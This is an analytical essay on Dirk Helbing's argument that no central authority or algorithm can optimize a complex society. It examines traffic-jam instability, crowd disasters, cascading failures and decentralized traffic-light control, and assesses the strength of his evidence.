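# Dirk Helbing's complexity-science argument against centralized algorithmic control of society

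## What Helbing argues, and against whom

Dirk Helbing is a physicist and professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. Since about 2013 he has argued that no ruler or machine, however much data it holds, can steer a complex society to an optimum. He earned a doctorate in physics at Stuttgart in 1992, headed an institute of transport and economics in Dresden from 2000, and moved to Zurich in 2007. He began his research by studying pedestrians. In his social force model, simulated walkers speed up, slow down or turn in response to "forces" that represent motives, such as the wish to reach a destination or keep some distance from other people. When two streams of walkers meet head-on, they form lanes without signs or police to direct them.

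Such a crowd is a complex system. Its overall behaviour comes from the interactions of its parts, and nobody can infer it by studying each part alone. Helbing went on to study road traffic, supply chains and epidemics in the same way, and he thinks whole societies are complex systems too. He drew the political consequences most fully in *The Dream of Controlling the World* (Helbing, 2017), the printed version of a 2016 talk at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences.

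### The wise king

Helbing disputes the idea that more data gives more knowledge, more knowledge gives more power, and more power gives more success. He called this chain of inferences the "magic formula" in *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, a short 2017 essay for Edge. The chain leads to a "benevolent dictator" or "wise king", his names for a well-meaning central authority that would use all available data to choose the best course for society. Helbing grants this ruler good intentions and, for the sake of argument, complete surveillance, but still expects it to fail.

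It is less clear who defends the idea. Helbing traces it to Chris Anderson, the *Wired* author who argued in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory" that large amounts of data make the scientific method obsolete. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing (2015) called this an "almost religious belief" and proposed testing it by feeding universal learning algorithms masses of experimental physics data to see whether they find the laws of nature without human help. But Anderson's thesis, as Helbing reported it there, concerned science. Helbing's 2017 retelling extends it from replacing theory to choosing the right course for the world. In *Google as God?*, Helbing (2013) also quoted Ira Hunt, the CIA technology chief, on the agency's wish to collect everything and keep it forever, but Hunt was talking about intelligence gathering. The benevolent dictator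 is best read as a composite, a tendency that Helbing sees in security agencies, technology firms and some governments.

Helbing uses Singapore and China as real-world examples. An article published by Deutsche Telekom counts Singapore among the new "cybernetic societies", which steer themselves by constant measurement and feedback, and describes it as a country that considers itself a social laboratory. China matters more to the argument. Helbing wrote that it was testing a "citizen score", a single number for each person's obedience that could decide what job they get, what interest they pay and which countries they may visit. He cited a 2015 blog post from the American Civil Liberties Union and a 2016 briefing in *The Economist*, though he added that this was "the plan, at least in China". China never introduced a single nationwide score. Its social credit system is a patchwork of court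 blacklists, compliance records that mostly concern companies, and local point schemes of limited reach. The blacklists can keep a debtor off planes and fast trains, but China does not optimize its whole population by score, so it is not evidence that a state which did so would fail.

### The argument in premises

Helbing does not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. A central authority can steer a society to an optimum only if it knows the right goal function (the quantity that an optimizer has to make as large or as small as possible), and only if the society changes slowly enough, is predictable enough and is simple enough.
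2. Modern societies meet none of these four conditions.
3. Densely connected societies are prone to systemic instability: small disturbances grow and spread, so that the system fails even when every part behaves properly.
4. They also have combinatorial complexity: the number of possible configurations explodes as the system gains parts, and it outruns both data and computers.
5. Central direction destroys diversity, on which societies depend for innovation, collective intelligence and recovery from shocks.
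6. Therefore a benevolent dictator will fail, however much data it has.
7. Changing the rules by which people and firms interact can produce a wanted order without central commands.
8. Therefore societies should rely on distributed control, in which many local units respond to local conditions and coordinate with their neighbours.

Helbing sets out the four conditions in the Edge essay, where he says that data-driven optimization "would work perhaps" if they held, and then denies each one. He argues that nobody knows whether the goal should be national product, sustainability, average lifespan or happiness. He also argues that innovation keeps changing the world, that much of what happens emerges from interaction and is hardly predictable, and that new connections keep making the world more complex.

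Three of these conditions are matters of degree, and Helbing gives no thresholds. A health ministry that orders vaccines needs far less foresight than a planner who sets every price. Premise 2 is plausible for society as a whole and for a single overall optimum, but we can't infer from it how many smaller problems a central office could handle well.

Helbing and Michael Mäs built a deterministic model that predicted 96 per cent of the individual decisions in a laboratory study but predicted the collective outcome badly. Adding random noise made the forecasts of individuals worse and the forecast of the group much better. A few small deviations can set off a chain reaction that changes the collective outcome, and a model without deviations misses this. Helbing concludes that policy makers do not need mass surveillance. That seems right, because predicting nearly every individual decision was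 not enough to predict what the group would do. The experiment is weaker evidence against prediction itself, because the noisy model did rather well at forecasting the group, which is the level a government would care about.

Premises 3 and 4 explain why the conditions fail. Helbing's standard examples of instability are traffic jams, crowd disasters and the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, which began a cascade (a chain of failures in which each one makes the next more likely) through hundreds of American banks. For combinatorial complexity, he often cites the traffic lights of a large city. Premise 5 covers the case where the dictator does find the optimum. Imposing it would remove the variety that society needs when conditions change. Helbing (2015) argues in *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* that in a diverse system some units are likely to keep working after a shock,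 and a solution to the new problem may already exist somewhere.

Helbing's final conclusion needs more support, because a dictator who misses the optimum might still do better than the alternatives, which miss it too. He therefore needs comparisons, and those he gives are uneven. He points to economic decline in Hungary and Turkey under autocratic leaders, but neither country was run by an optimizing algorithm. He also argues that optimization produces growth that flattens out, and illustrates this with a chart of world trade, which can flatten for many reasons. Better evidence comes from a cross-country analysis by Heinrich Nax and Anke Schorr, which he quotes in the Edge essay. It found that in the most developed democracies, a retreat from democracy brings short-run economic gains but lower long-run growth. This finding is about political regimes, so it bears only indirectly on control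 by data.

### Guided self-organization

Helbing's alternative is guided self-organization, which means setting the rules and feedback by which parts of a system interact so that a desired order arises without central commands. Helbing and Balietti (2010) argued in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* that if the parts interact weakly, a regulator can influence the system from outside by changing the conditions around it. If they interact strongly, the system's own dynamics overwhelm the outside influence, and changing the interactions themselves is more promising. Their example is a driver-assistance system that steadies traffic flow by changing how cars follow one another.

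For the economy, Helbing proposes measuring externalities, the effects of an action on others that the actor neither pays for nor is paid for. Sensors would track effects such as noise, pollution and the reuse of materials, and a "multi-dimensional value exchange system" would turn the readings into several separate kinds of gains and losses. He wants several kinds because he thinks money alone is too narrow a signal. People and firms would then adjust to these gains and losses by themselves.

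This remedy is still subject to the first of the four conditions, because someone has to decide which order is wanted and which effects count as harm. Helbing can reply that a designer of rules needs to know less than a commander does, and that several measures leave more room for disagreement than one. Both replies have some force, but they reduce the problem of choosing a goal without removing it.

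### "Cannot work" and "would be wrong"

Helbing argues that central optimization of society cannot succeed, and that it would be wrong even if it did. He made both claims in one sentence of *Google as God?*, writing that only a very simple society would permit such optimization, "but who would want to live in it?" He compared people who always did what a super-intelligent institution thought right to children who always obey their parents and never learn to decide for themselves.

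A large advance in computing or forecasting could weaken the first claim without affecting the second. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) separates the two more carefully than Helbing does. It argues that even if an AI could foresee every response to its own actions, its one-sided optimization would still lack legitimacy, because open societies settle common rules through public reasoning. On this view, a solution that lacks legitimacy is inadmissible, however efficient it is.

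Helbing rarely needs the distinction because he believes that freedom and efficiency go together. In 2015 he wrote that autonomous decision-making and democracy are also "the basis of greater efficiency and success". But Nax and Schorr's short-run gains suggest that governments sometimes have to choose between freedom and efficiency, and then only the moral claim can support his argument.

### From 2010 to 2026

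Helbing had made parts of this argument by 2010, when he and Balietti wrote that trying to control socio-economic systems was inadequate and worked badly, since such systems often resist pressure and may change abruptly near a tipping point. They also warned that naive optimization makes a system more fragile by removing variety and spare capacity. In 2013, *Google as God?* turned this engineering advice into a political argument against the benevolent dictator, with privacy as one of the things at stake. In his 2015 essay on complexity, Helbing predicted that central control would work less and less well over time because complexity grows faster than data, and much faster than processing power.

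Late in 2015, Helbing and eight co-authors, among them the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, published the Digital Manifesto in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. *Scientific American* published the English version, *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (Helbing, Frey et al., 2017), in February 2017. The manifesto's ten principles begin with decentralizing information systems and include supporting social and economic diversity. The Edge essay and the Leopoldina text followed in the same year.

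Advanced AI has not changed his position much. Helbing and Mahajan (2025), in *Repairing, Reviving, and Upgrading Democracies in the Age of AI*, found that recent technological and institutional shifts had undermined decentralized decision-making and self-correction. Helbing (2025), in *Emerging Cybernetic Societies in the Age of Nano-, Neuro-and Quantum Technologies*, saw "great opportunities" in data-driven governance along with serious ethical problems, a milder tone than the talk of failure in 2017. The clearest recent statement is *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), with Helbing as the last of four authors. It lists ten challenges for AI systems that govern societies, including all the old reasons: complexity grows faster than data, there is no established science for choosing the goal function, instabilities defeat control, and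 top-down direction weakens innovation. It adds limits from mathematical logic, such as Gödel's undecidability, but does not explain how these would affect a government in practice. The paper also supports using AI to help with voting, deliberation and local self-government.

That welcome is consistent with Helbing's earlier views. In 2015 he already thought it "just a matter of time" until machines outdid people, and he preferred a distributed collective intelligence to a few extremely powerful superintelligences. His argument never depended on AI staying weak. Pournaras and colleagues give no measurement of how far current systems have moved the limits they list.

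### FuturICT and the limit he concedes

Before Helbing wrote in 2017 that a "digital crystal ball" must fail, he had spent years seeking European money for FuturICT, a project that looked rather like one. It was among six candidates for the European Commission's flagship research programme, but in 2013 the Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain. Helbing (2011), in *FuturICT*, described a Planetary Nervous System of sensors that would gather data in real time, a Living Earth Simulator that would explore possible futures, and a Global Participatory Platform that would open the results to citizens. The 2010 white paper had described possible simulations with up to 10 billion agents.

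Helbing defends the simulator by saying that it would serve a different purpose from the dictator's. The same plan already states that even the most powerful computers cannot optimize a strongly connected system in real time. *FuturICT* (2012) likewise rejects classical planning for such systems and names guided self-organisation as a key concept. People were to use models to compare the probable effects of different rules before adopting them. A section headed "What FuturICT Will NOT Do" rules out collecting all the world's data or copying every individual into a giant simulation. Helbing expected norms, laws and imitation to make collective behaviour simpler than individual minds, and he thought short-term forecasts, like those for the weather, would be good enough. In the most persuasive example, Helbing and Balietti argue that a mechanism that destroys financial bubbles while they are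 still small would limit them without anyone having to predict when one will burst.

So the two positions are consistent, at least in theory, but a worry about power remains. Helbing and Balietti shared it, since they wanted an ethics committee, licences for users and a way for several authorized people to switch the software off together. At the Leopoldina, the economist Alan Kirman feared that Helbing wanted an invisible hand to reach down from the government and tell people how to act. Helbing denied it. When a guest asked who would control the platforms, he said they should be publicly managed and named Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap as models, though neither sets incentives for an entire economy.

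In the same discussion Helbing conceded that top-down optimization is fine for problems that are not computationally difficult and need no innovation. He expected future societies to combine central and local organization, as the principle of subsidiarity requires, with higher levels taking on only what lower ones cannot manage. This position is much more moderate than the claim that society is the wrong kind of thing to optimize, and easier to defend. It also makes the line between central and local control depend partly on technology, because a problem too hard to compute in 2017 may be easy later and would then pass to the centre under Helbing's rule, unless it also needed innovation.

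## Traffic jams and crowd disasters: failure without anyone at fault

Helbing thinks systemic instability would defeat even a ruler with unlimited computing power, although faster computers could let a central authority handle more problems. He argued in his 2013 *Nature* article, *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, that an unstable system will get out of control sooner or later, even if the people in charge are skilled, do their best and have all the data and technology they want. His favourite example is a traffic jam that forms without an accident, roadworks or a reckless driver.

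### How a jam starts from nothing

Helbing described the mechanism in a 2014 draft chapter on his blog. On a busy road, one driver slows down slightly. The next driver reacts a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to brake harder. The third brakes harder still, and a driver further back eventually stops. Cars leave the front of the queue while others join its rear, so the jam travels backwards along the road. When cars are far apart, drivers can absorb the slowdown by letting the gap shrink a little. Above a critical density, the disturbance grows from car to car.

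A simple car-following model reproduces this. Let v be a car's speed, h the distance to the car ahead, V(h) the speed the driver would like at that distance, and τ the time the driver takes to adjust:

dv/dt = (V(h) − v)/τ

Masako Bando and collaborators introduced this equation, which *Optimal separation between vehicles for maximum through a light signal* (2017) applies to identical cars on a closed loop. On such a loop, all the cars can in principle keep the same speed and the same spacing forever. But this smooth flow is unstable if

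V′(h) > 1/(2τ)

where V′(h) is the amount by which the desired speed rises for each extra metre of distance. To see why, suppose the speed of the car ahead wobbles slightly with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed then wobbles at the same frequency, and the size of the wobble changes by the factor V′/√((V′ − τω²)² + ω²). This factor is greater than 1 when ω² is less than (2τV′ − 1)/τ², and no wobble can meet that condition unless 2τV′ is greater than 1.

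Suppose that drivers about 10 metres apart want to go 0.8 metres per second faster for each extra metre of gap, and that they take one second to adjust. V′ is then 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the flow is unstable. A wobble that repeats every 11 or 12 seconds grows by about 8 per cent from one car to the next, and after 20 cars it is about four and a half times as large. If the drivers adjusted in half a second, the threshold would be 1, and the same wobble would shrink by about 6 per cent per car, to less than a third of its original size after 20 cars.

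Longer gaps also make traffic more stable. On a fairly empty road, drivers already travel at about the speed they want, so an extra metre of gap has little effect on their speed. If V′ were only 0.1, drivers could take almost five seconds to adjust and the flow would still be stable.

### The ring-road experiments

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour. At first the cars flowed freely. Then small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the cluster of stopped cars moved backwards around the circle. The track had no bottleneck to cause the jam. Helbing uses the experiment to argue that such jams result "unavoidably" from the interactions between vehicles, and that drivers are wrong to blame each other's lack of skill.

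A larger experiment measured the density at which jams form. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, had 52 students take turns driving identical cars around a 314-metre circle in a baseball stadium, with between 10 and 40 cars on the track at a time. Traffic flowed with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, though with 28 to 30 cars both smooth and jammed flow occurred at the same density, so a small disturbance could determine which one resulted. The jams moved backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, roughly as they do on real expressways.

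But on the first of the two days, the fluctuations in speed did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and excluded all of that day's sessions except the warm-ups from their analysis. That was reasonable for a study of normal driving, but the excluded sessions matter for Helbing's argument because they suggest that whether a jam is unavoidable depends on how people drive.

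It is also uncertain how well a slow circular track represents a motorway. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier experiments ran well below highway speeds, and they designed a "virtual ring" on a straight road to test phantom jams at realistic speeds. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that waves on the ring roads were about ten times as dense as on real freeways. Helbing also wrote that traffic jams mostly start at known bottlenecks. A road authority therefore usually knows where to expect jams, even if it can't predict which driver will trigger one.

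### Would it help to read every driver's mind?

If real drivers followed the equation above exactly, a traffic centre that knew every driver's position, speed and intentions could calculate a jam before it formed. The jam would still form, because the centre's knowledge does not change the speeds drivers want or the time they take to adjust. To this extent, Helbing is right that information is not enough.

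Real drivers also depart from any rule now and then, and the laboratory study by Mäs and Helbing shows how much this can matter. Their deterministic model was wrong about only 4 per cent of individual decisions, yet it wrongly predicted how the groups would behave. At that error rate, if 20 people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them departs from the model is about 56 per cent in every round. Adding random noise to the model made it possible to identify the conditions under which such departures would matter. By analogy, a traffic centre might not foresee which driver will start a jam but could still work out which roads are likely to jam and at what traffic density.

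A centre that can act on what it knows is in a much stronger position than one that can only observe. In an experiment described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern and colleagues, 2017), a stop-and-go wave appeared among 21 cars on a ring after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds the researchers switched one car to a controller that aimed for a steady 6.5 metres per second, and this single car dissolved the wave. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back once a human drove the car again.

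### One hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022 an American research consortium tested the idea by putting 100 partly automated cars into ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of one of these cars, a Toyota with a modified cruise control. Its controller continually calculated three accelerations: one that would avoid a collision, one that would bring the car towards a target speed, and one that anticipated the moves of the car in front. It then applied the lowest.

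Speed variance was 52 per cent lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. The waves reappeared after about 600 metres, and when Hayat and colleagues included all the cars up to 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5 per cent higher than in front. These figures come from one car and one wave, so they are good evidence that local damping is possible, but not of how large it is on average. They also suggest that a road needs many such cars, spaced fairly closely.

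The full fleet combined central and local control. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the upper layer, the Speed Planner, as "a centralized optimal control algorithm". The planner gathered live traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then managed its acceleration and braking. The Toyota could also estimate a target speed from its own sensors if it received no data about the road ahead. Helbing's preference for local control fits the lower layer well, but the engineers evidently also valued a view of the whole road.

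Ji and colleagues list a 12 to 16 per cent reduction in carbon dioxide for one field test with several controlled vehicles. They also estimated the possible reduction from nine weeks of traffic on Interstate 24. For each trip, they calculated the smoothest drive that took the same time and never fell more than a tenth of a mile behind the car's actual path. Driven this way, passenger cars would have emitted 10 to 14 per cent less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. The distance limit matters because dissolving a wave can take up to a fifth of a mile of empty road, which tempts other drivers to cut in and those behind to tailgate. Because the calculation holds travel time fixed, it cannot show whether smoother traffic would shorten trips.

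Authorities can also act against these waves from the roadside, and *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) lists field tests of variable speed limits for this purpose.

None of this contradicts the mathematics of instability. An engineer who shortens τ or makes a driver less sensitive to the gap moves the flow back to the stable side of the threshold. Helbing partly concedes this in the *Nature* article, writing that real-time management "may overcome instabilities caused by delayed feedback or lack of information". The concession is large because the phantom jam is an instability caused by delayed feedback, and the same article classifies it under "wrong timing". In *Global networks must be redesigned, professor says* (2013), an ETH Zurich press release, he says that real-time data would improve the management of many systems but cannot compensate for a bad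 design, such as that of the financial system. This version of the claim is convincing, but it leaves open who should do the redesigning.

### Crowds

Crowd disasters are Helbing's most serious example. When people stand so close that they touch, small pushes pass from body to body and add up, until people can no longer choose where they move. Some stumble, others fall over them, and those underneath may suffocate. Helbing calls the resulting sudden movements a "crowd quake". He argues that policing aimed at better behaviour can't prevent them, because they can occur without anyone misbehaving.

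On 12 January 2006, more than 340 pilgrims died at the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca, where pilgrims throw pebbles in a ritual stoning of the devil. Helbing, Anders Johansson and Habib Al-Abideen studied video recordings of the crowd and found that its smooth flow had turned first into stop-and-go waves and then into irregular movements in all directions, which they called crowd turbulence. Four years later, at the Love Parade music festival in Duisburg, Germany, visitors arrived and left by the same ramp. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* reports 21 dead and hundreds injured.

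Newer measurements cast doubt on the word "turbulence". In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years. More than 5,000 people pack into a square of about 50 by 20 metres. When the density passed about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in small orbits, each lasting about 18 seconds. The rhythm depended on the size of the space, not on music or a signal, and when security staff split the crowd in two, both halves oscillated faster. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of motion in recordings of the Love Parade, at about eight people per square metre, and concluded that crowd quakes are "not turbulent but periodic".

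This finding supports Helbing's main point that a dense crowd can start to move in ways nobody in it intends, but it weakens his suggestion that such a system is hardly predictable. The oscillation begins abruptly, and a camera can detect it without tracking anyone, while people are still moving less than a body's width. Gu and colleagues propose using it as an early warning. A warning only saves lives if the organisers can still open an exit or stop the inflow, and nobody has yet shown that it would come early enough. The Pamplona crowd also oscillates every year without a disaster, so the instability alone isn't enough to cause one. Walls, slopes, exits and the pressure of new arrivals must matter as well, and organisers choose most of these.

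After 2006 the Saudi authorities replaced the Jamarat Bridge with a multi-level structure, separated the entrances from the exits, and introduced one-way routes and timetables for groups of pilgrims. Helbing was among their advisers. Pilgrims still found their own way through the crowd, as in guided self-organization, but a central authority planned and enforced the measures.

On 24 September 2015 two streams of pilgrims collided in the streets leading to the bridge. Saudi Arabia reported 769 deaths, but the Associated Press counted more than 2,400 by adding up figures from the pilgrims' home countries. Helbing suspects that the organisers had begun to plan for short travel times instead of safety. His work as an adviser gave him some knowledge of the planning, but also a stake in the reputation of the earlier safety measures. The Saudi health minister blamed pilgrims who had ignored instructions,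 and Iranian officials blamed the closure of a route. Saudi Arabia has not published a full investigation. If Helbing is right, the disaster is a poor example of failure without fault, because the organisers chose the wrong goal.

### Cascades and the cost of recovery

Jams and crowd quakes grow as neighbours amplify disturbances. The damage from a cascade can also use up the resources needed for repair. The 2013 article simulates this with a model based on an epidemic with air travel. The model has 2,500 nodes on a square grid, most of them connected only to their four nearest neighbours. A few have an extra link to a distant node, like an airline route. In each step, an infected node has an 8 per cent chance of infecting each healthy neighbour. It also has a 40 per cent chance of recovering, if the common budget can cover the cost. Each recovery costs 80 units, and each healthy node contributes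 one unit per step.

Even when every node is healthy, the budget receives only 2,500 units per step, enough for about 31 recoveries. If 76 nodes are infected, just 3 per cent of the network, about 30 recover in each step, and the cost roughly equals the income from the healthy nodes. With more infections than that, the system draws on its savings. As long as the savings last, an infected node with four neighbours infects on average at most 0.8 others before it recovers, so a local outbreak tends to die out. Once they are gone, recoveries nearly stop and the infection spreads explosively. Extra long-distance links bring this point closer, which is why Helbing warns that a few additional airline connections can make the difference between a contained disease and a pandemic.

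The model shows how a system can look healthy until shortly before it collapses. It does not show that real health services or banks are near such a point, because Helbing chose the costs and probabilities for illustration. Its most obvious lesson is to keep a reserve and use it early, and Helbing calls for a strong effort to stop cascades "right at the beginning". Someone who watches the whole network is well placed to do that, so the model does not count against central action as such.

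Helbing makes a more radical argument about cases where early action fails. In some strongly connected systems, very large failures are so common that the average damage has no finite value. He writes that even all the data in the world would not make the outcome predictable or controllable in such cases. Strictly, the average can lack a finite value only in an infinitely large system. In a network of 2,500 nodes, at most 2,500 can fail, so the average is finite. The more practical worry is that it may still be impossible to estimate from a short record of past disasters.

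Power grids show what better design might involve. On 4 November 2006 operators switched off a line in northern Germany to let a ship pass, and within minutes parts of Europe as far away as Portugal lost power. The operators had run a computer simulation first, but according to Helbing it did not test for another line failing at the same time. In a later simulation of the European grid, strengthening certain parts made the cascade of failures larger, because weak elements had been acting as circuit breakers.

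Helbing wants similar breaking points elsewhere, along with backup systems, limits on size, and a fee on financial transactions that takes effect when markets fall. These would contain a failure without anyone giving orders. But a bank has little reason to agree to be the breaking point, or to stay small for the sake of its competitors, so a regulator would have to impose most of these safeguards.

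## Traffic lights and economic plans: too many combinations to compute

In *Google as God?*, Helbing wrote that supercomputers cannot optimize the traffic lights of a large city in real time, because the computational effort "explodes with the size and complexity of the system". He concluded that all the computers in the world would never be enough to optimize an economy and a society. This is a different problem from phantom jams, which a traffic centre may be unable to prevent even if it knows everything about every car. With traffic lights, the centre cannot compute the best instructions in time.

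### Counting the combinations

If each junction has only two settings, green for north–south traffic or green for east–west, ten junctions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint settings, and a computer can try them all in an instant. A hundred junctions have about 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion settings per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all for a single moment. Real controllers also set the order, length and starting time of each green phase. Faster machines hardly help, because every extra junction doubles the number of settings. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more junctions in the same time.

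But the number of combinations measures only how much work it would take to try them all. A hundred names have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, yet a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than 600 comparisons.

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, note that finding the optimal control of traffic lights is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns exact solutions and the worst case. For example, finding the shortest round trip through many points is also NP-hard, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest one through 85,900 points on a computer chip. That took more than a century of processor time, whereas an ordinary computer can very quickly find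 a route within a few per cent of the shortest. Some other NP-hard problems are hard to approximate even roughly, so each problem has to be assessed separately.

Lämmer and Helbing suggest that a traffic-light controller could use approximation to find solutions in real time that achieve, say, 95 per cent of the best performance. The figure is illustrative, but the reasoning is sound. It also counts against Helbing's wider claim, because a central office can use approximations too, and NP-hardness would matter little to a benevolent dictator who came within 5 per cent of the optimum.

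Lämmer and Helbing's better argument for local control is that traffic can be forecast only a short time ahead, however fast the computer. The number of arriving cars varies so much from minute to minute that a plan for the average rush hour never quite fits an actual one, and the lights also change the flows they respond to.

### Lights that the traffic controls

Cities usually calculate traffic-light timetables in advance for typical situations and repeat them in a fixed cycle. In Lämmer and Helbing's method, each junction controls its own lights. They took the idea from pedestrians at a narrow passage, where pressure builds up on the waiting side until the direction of flow reverses. The method is a practical example of guided self-organization, in which engineers write the rules but not the timetable.

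The controller at each junction forecasts traffic using sensors that count the cars entering the roads that lead to it. On a 500-metre road, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is counted 36 seconds before it reaches the junction. From these counts, the controller estimates n, the number of cars it could let through in the next green phase, and g, the green time they would need. The number n includes cars that are already waiting, cars that will join the queue, and any group that would arrive just as the queue clears. Such a group can pass without stopping, which is how green waves arise without a plan.

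The controller then calculates a priority for each stream of traffic and gives green to the highest:

π = n/(p + s + g)

Here s is the time left before the stream's light can turn green, and p is a penalty for interrupting the stream that has green now. For that stream, p is zero. The priority is therefore the number of cars served per second, counting the time lost in switching.

Suppose a one-lane side street has a green light and six cars waiting. One car leaves every two seconds, so g is 12 seconds and the street's priority is 6/12, or 0.5. Twenty cars are waiting on a two-lane main street, which can clear one car per second. If no other cars are coming and s and p are each 5 seconds, the main street's priority is 20/30, or 0.67, and the lights switch. If only five cars were waiting there, its priority would be 5/15, or 0.33, and the side street would keep its green light.

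The same example shows this rule's flaw. Once the main street has green, its priority is 1 for as long as it has a queue, while the side street's priority stays below 0.5 even if a hundred cars are waiting. In a simulation of one junction with two main streets and two side streets, the rule beat a fixed 120-second cycle in light traffic, but it failed once the traffic needed green for more than about 60 per cent of the time, because the side streets got too little green time.

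Junctions can also disrupt traffic at one another. Lämmer and Helbing simulated two junctions that each kept a light green until the queue had cleared, a policy that works well at a single junction. When they connected the two in both directions, each sometimes kept the light green for a street with no queue while other streets waited. The queues grew without limit, even though the roads had enough capacity for the traffic.

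The remedy is a second rule, which makes sure that no street waits too long. Engineers choose a desired interval T between one service of a street and the next, and a maximum interval Tmax. A street joins a waiting list when its expected number of cars reaches

qT(Tmax − z)/(Tmax − T)

where q is its average arrival rate and z is the interval since its last service, including the green time it is about to need. Take a side street with 180 cars an hour, a desired interval of 120 seconds and a maximum of 180. The threshold is six cars after 120 seconds, three after 150 and zero after 180, so even a nearly empty street gets its turn. While there are streets on the list, the junction ignores the priorities and serves them in order of arrival, each until its queue clears or it reaches a maximum green time.

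This second rule alone did worse than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic, but the two rules together did better at every level. The first rule saves time while there is spare capacity, and the second takes over only when a queue becomes critical. Lämmer and Helbing also derived a guarantee that the combination keeps queues finite whenever some fixed timetable with cycle time T could.

They then simulated an irregular grid of 81 junctions. Their method kept queues shorter than a fixed 90-second cycle did until about 18,700 vehicles an hour were entering the network, when neither method could stop queues from growing. The junctions fell into a partly regular rhythm, with many service intervals close to multiples of 18 seconds. But the fixed cycle was a weak baseline, because the junctions' cycles started at random times relative to one another, with no planned green waves. The model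 also left out queues that spill back and block the previous junction, which is how gridlock spreads.

Helbing, Deutsch and colleagues (2010), in *BioLogistics and the Struggle for Efficiency*, reported simulated reductions of 10 to 30 per cent in average delays. Lämmer and Helbing's *Self-Stabilizing Decentralized Signal Control of Realistic, Saturated Network Traffic*, published the same year, describes a simulation of central Dresden with 13 junctions, 68 pedestrian crossings and seven bus and tram lines. In that simulation, waiting times fell by 56 per cent for buses and trams, 36 per cent for pedestrians and 9 per cent for cars and lorries. Who gains most depends partly on the weights that engineers give to each group, and someone still has to choose those weights, along with T and Tmax.

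### Local and central systems on real streets

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a related system, Surtrac, in which each junction schedules its own approaching cars and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40 per cent compared with the city's previous timetables. This supports distributed control in practice, although any adaptive system might have improved on the old timetables.

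Google's Green Light is more centralized. It analyses driving data from Google Maps and recommends new timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023, when the system covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google reported early results of up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. "Up to" describes the best cases, so these figures are not comparable with Pittsburgh's averages. Still, the results suggest that a distant company with data from many cities can improve traffic-light timings without finding a global optimum.

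Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, further blurs the contrast between central and local control, because engineers can train a controller centrally on simulated traffic and then run a copy at every junction. Marcin Korecki and Helbing (2022) combined learning with explicit traffic rules in *Analytically Guided Reinforcement Learning for Green IT and Fluent Traffic*.

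Helbing's engineering work is also less one-sided than his slogan about supercomputers. An earlier patent, which Lämmer and Helbing describe as the basis of their method, describes a way to divide a city into districts, find several good solutions for each, and pick the combination that works best for the whole network. The 2008 method is the extreme case in which every district is a single junction. Helbing and colleagues also warn that self-organization does not lead to optimal outcomes by itself. They note that higher animals have a nervous system, apparently because signals that spread only from neighbour to neighbour would sometimes arrive too late. How much to centralize is therefore a practical question whose answer depends on the system.

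### The "complexity time bomb"

Helbing expects complexity to outgrow computing power even as computers improve. In *What the digital revolution means for us*, Helbing (2014) wrote that processing power doubles every 18 months and the amount of data every 12, while the complexity of networked systems grows faster still. At these rates, processing power grows about 100-fold in ten years and data about 1,000-fold. Elsewhere he describes complexity as growing factorially, like the number of ways to order a set of objects. Ten objects can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 in more than two billion billion.

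Helbing's comparison of growth rates is easy to confuse with his separate warning about connections. When Helbing (2014) asked on his blog whether humans had built a "complexity time bomb", he meant a world with so many connections that cascades would eventually put it out of control, and he did not compare growth rates. Evidence for this warning comes from models and from real blackouts and bank failures. The comparison of growth rates has much less support, because Helbing's graph is schematic and its complexity curve does not plot a measured quantity.

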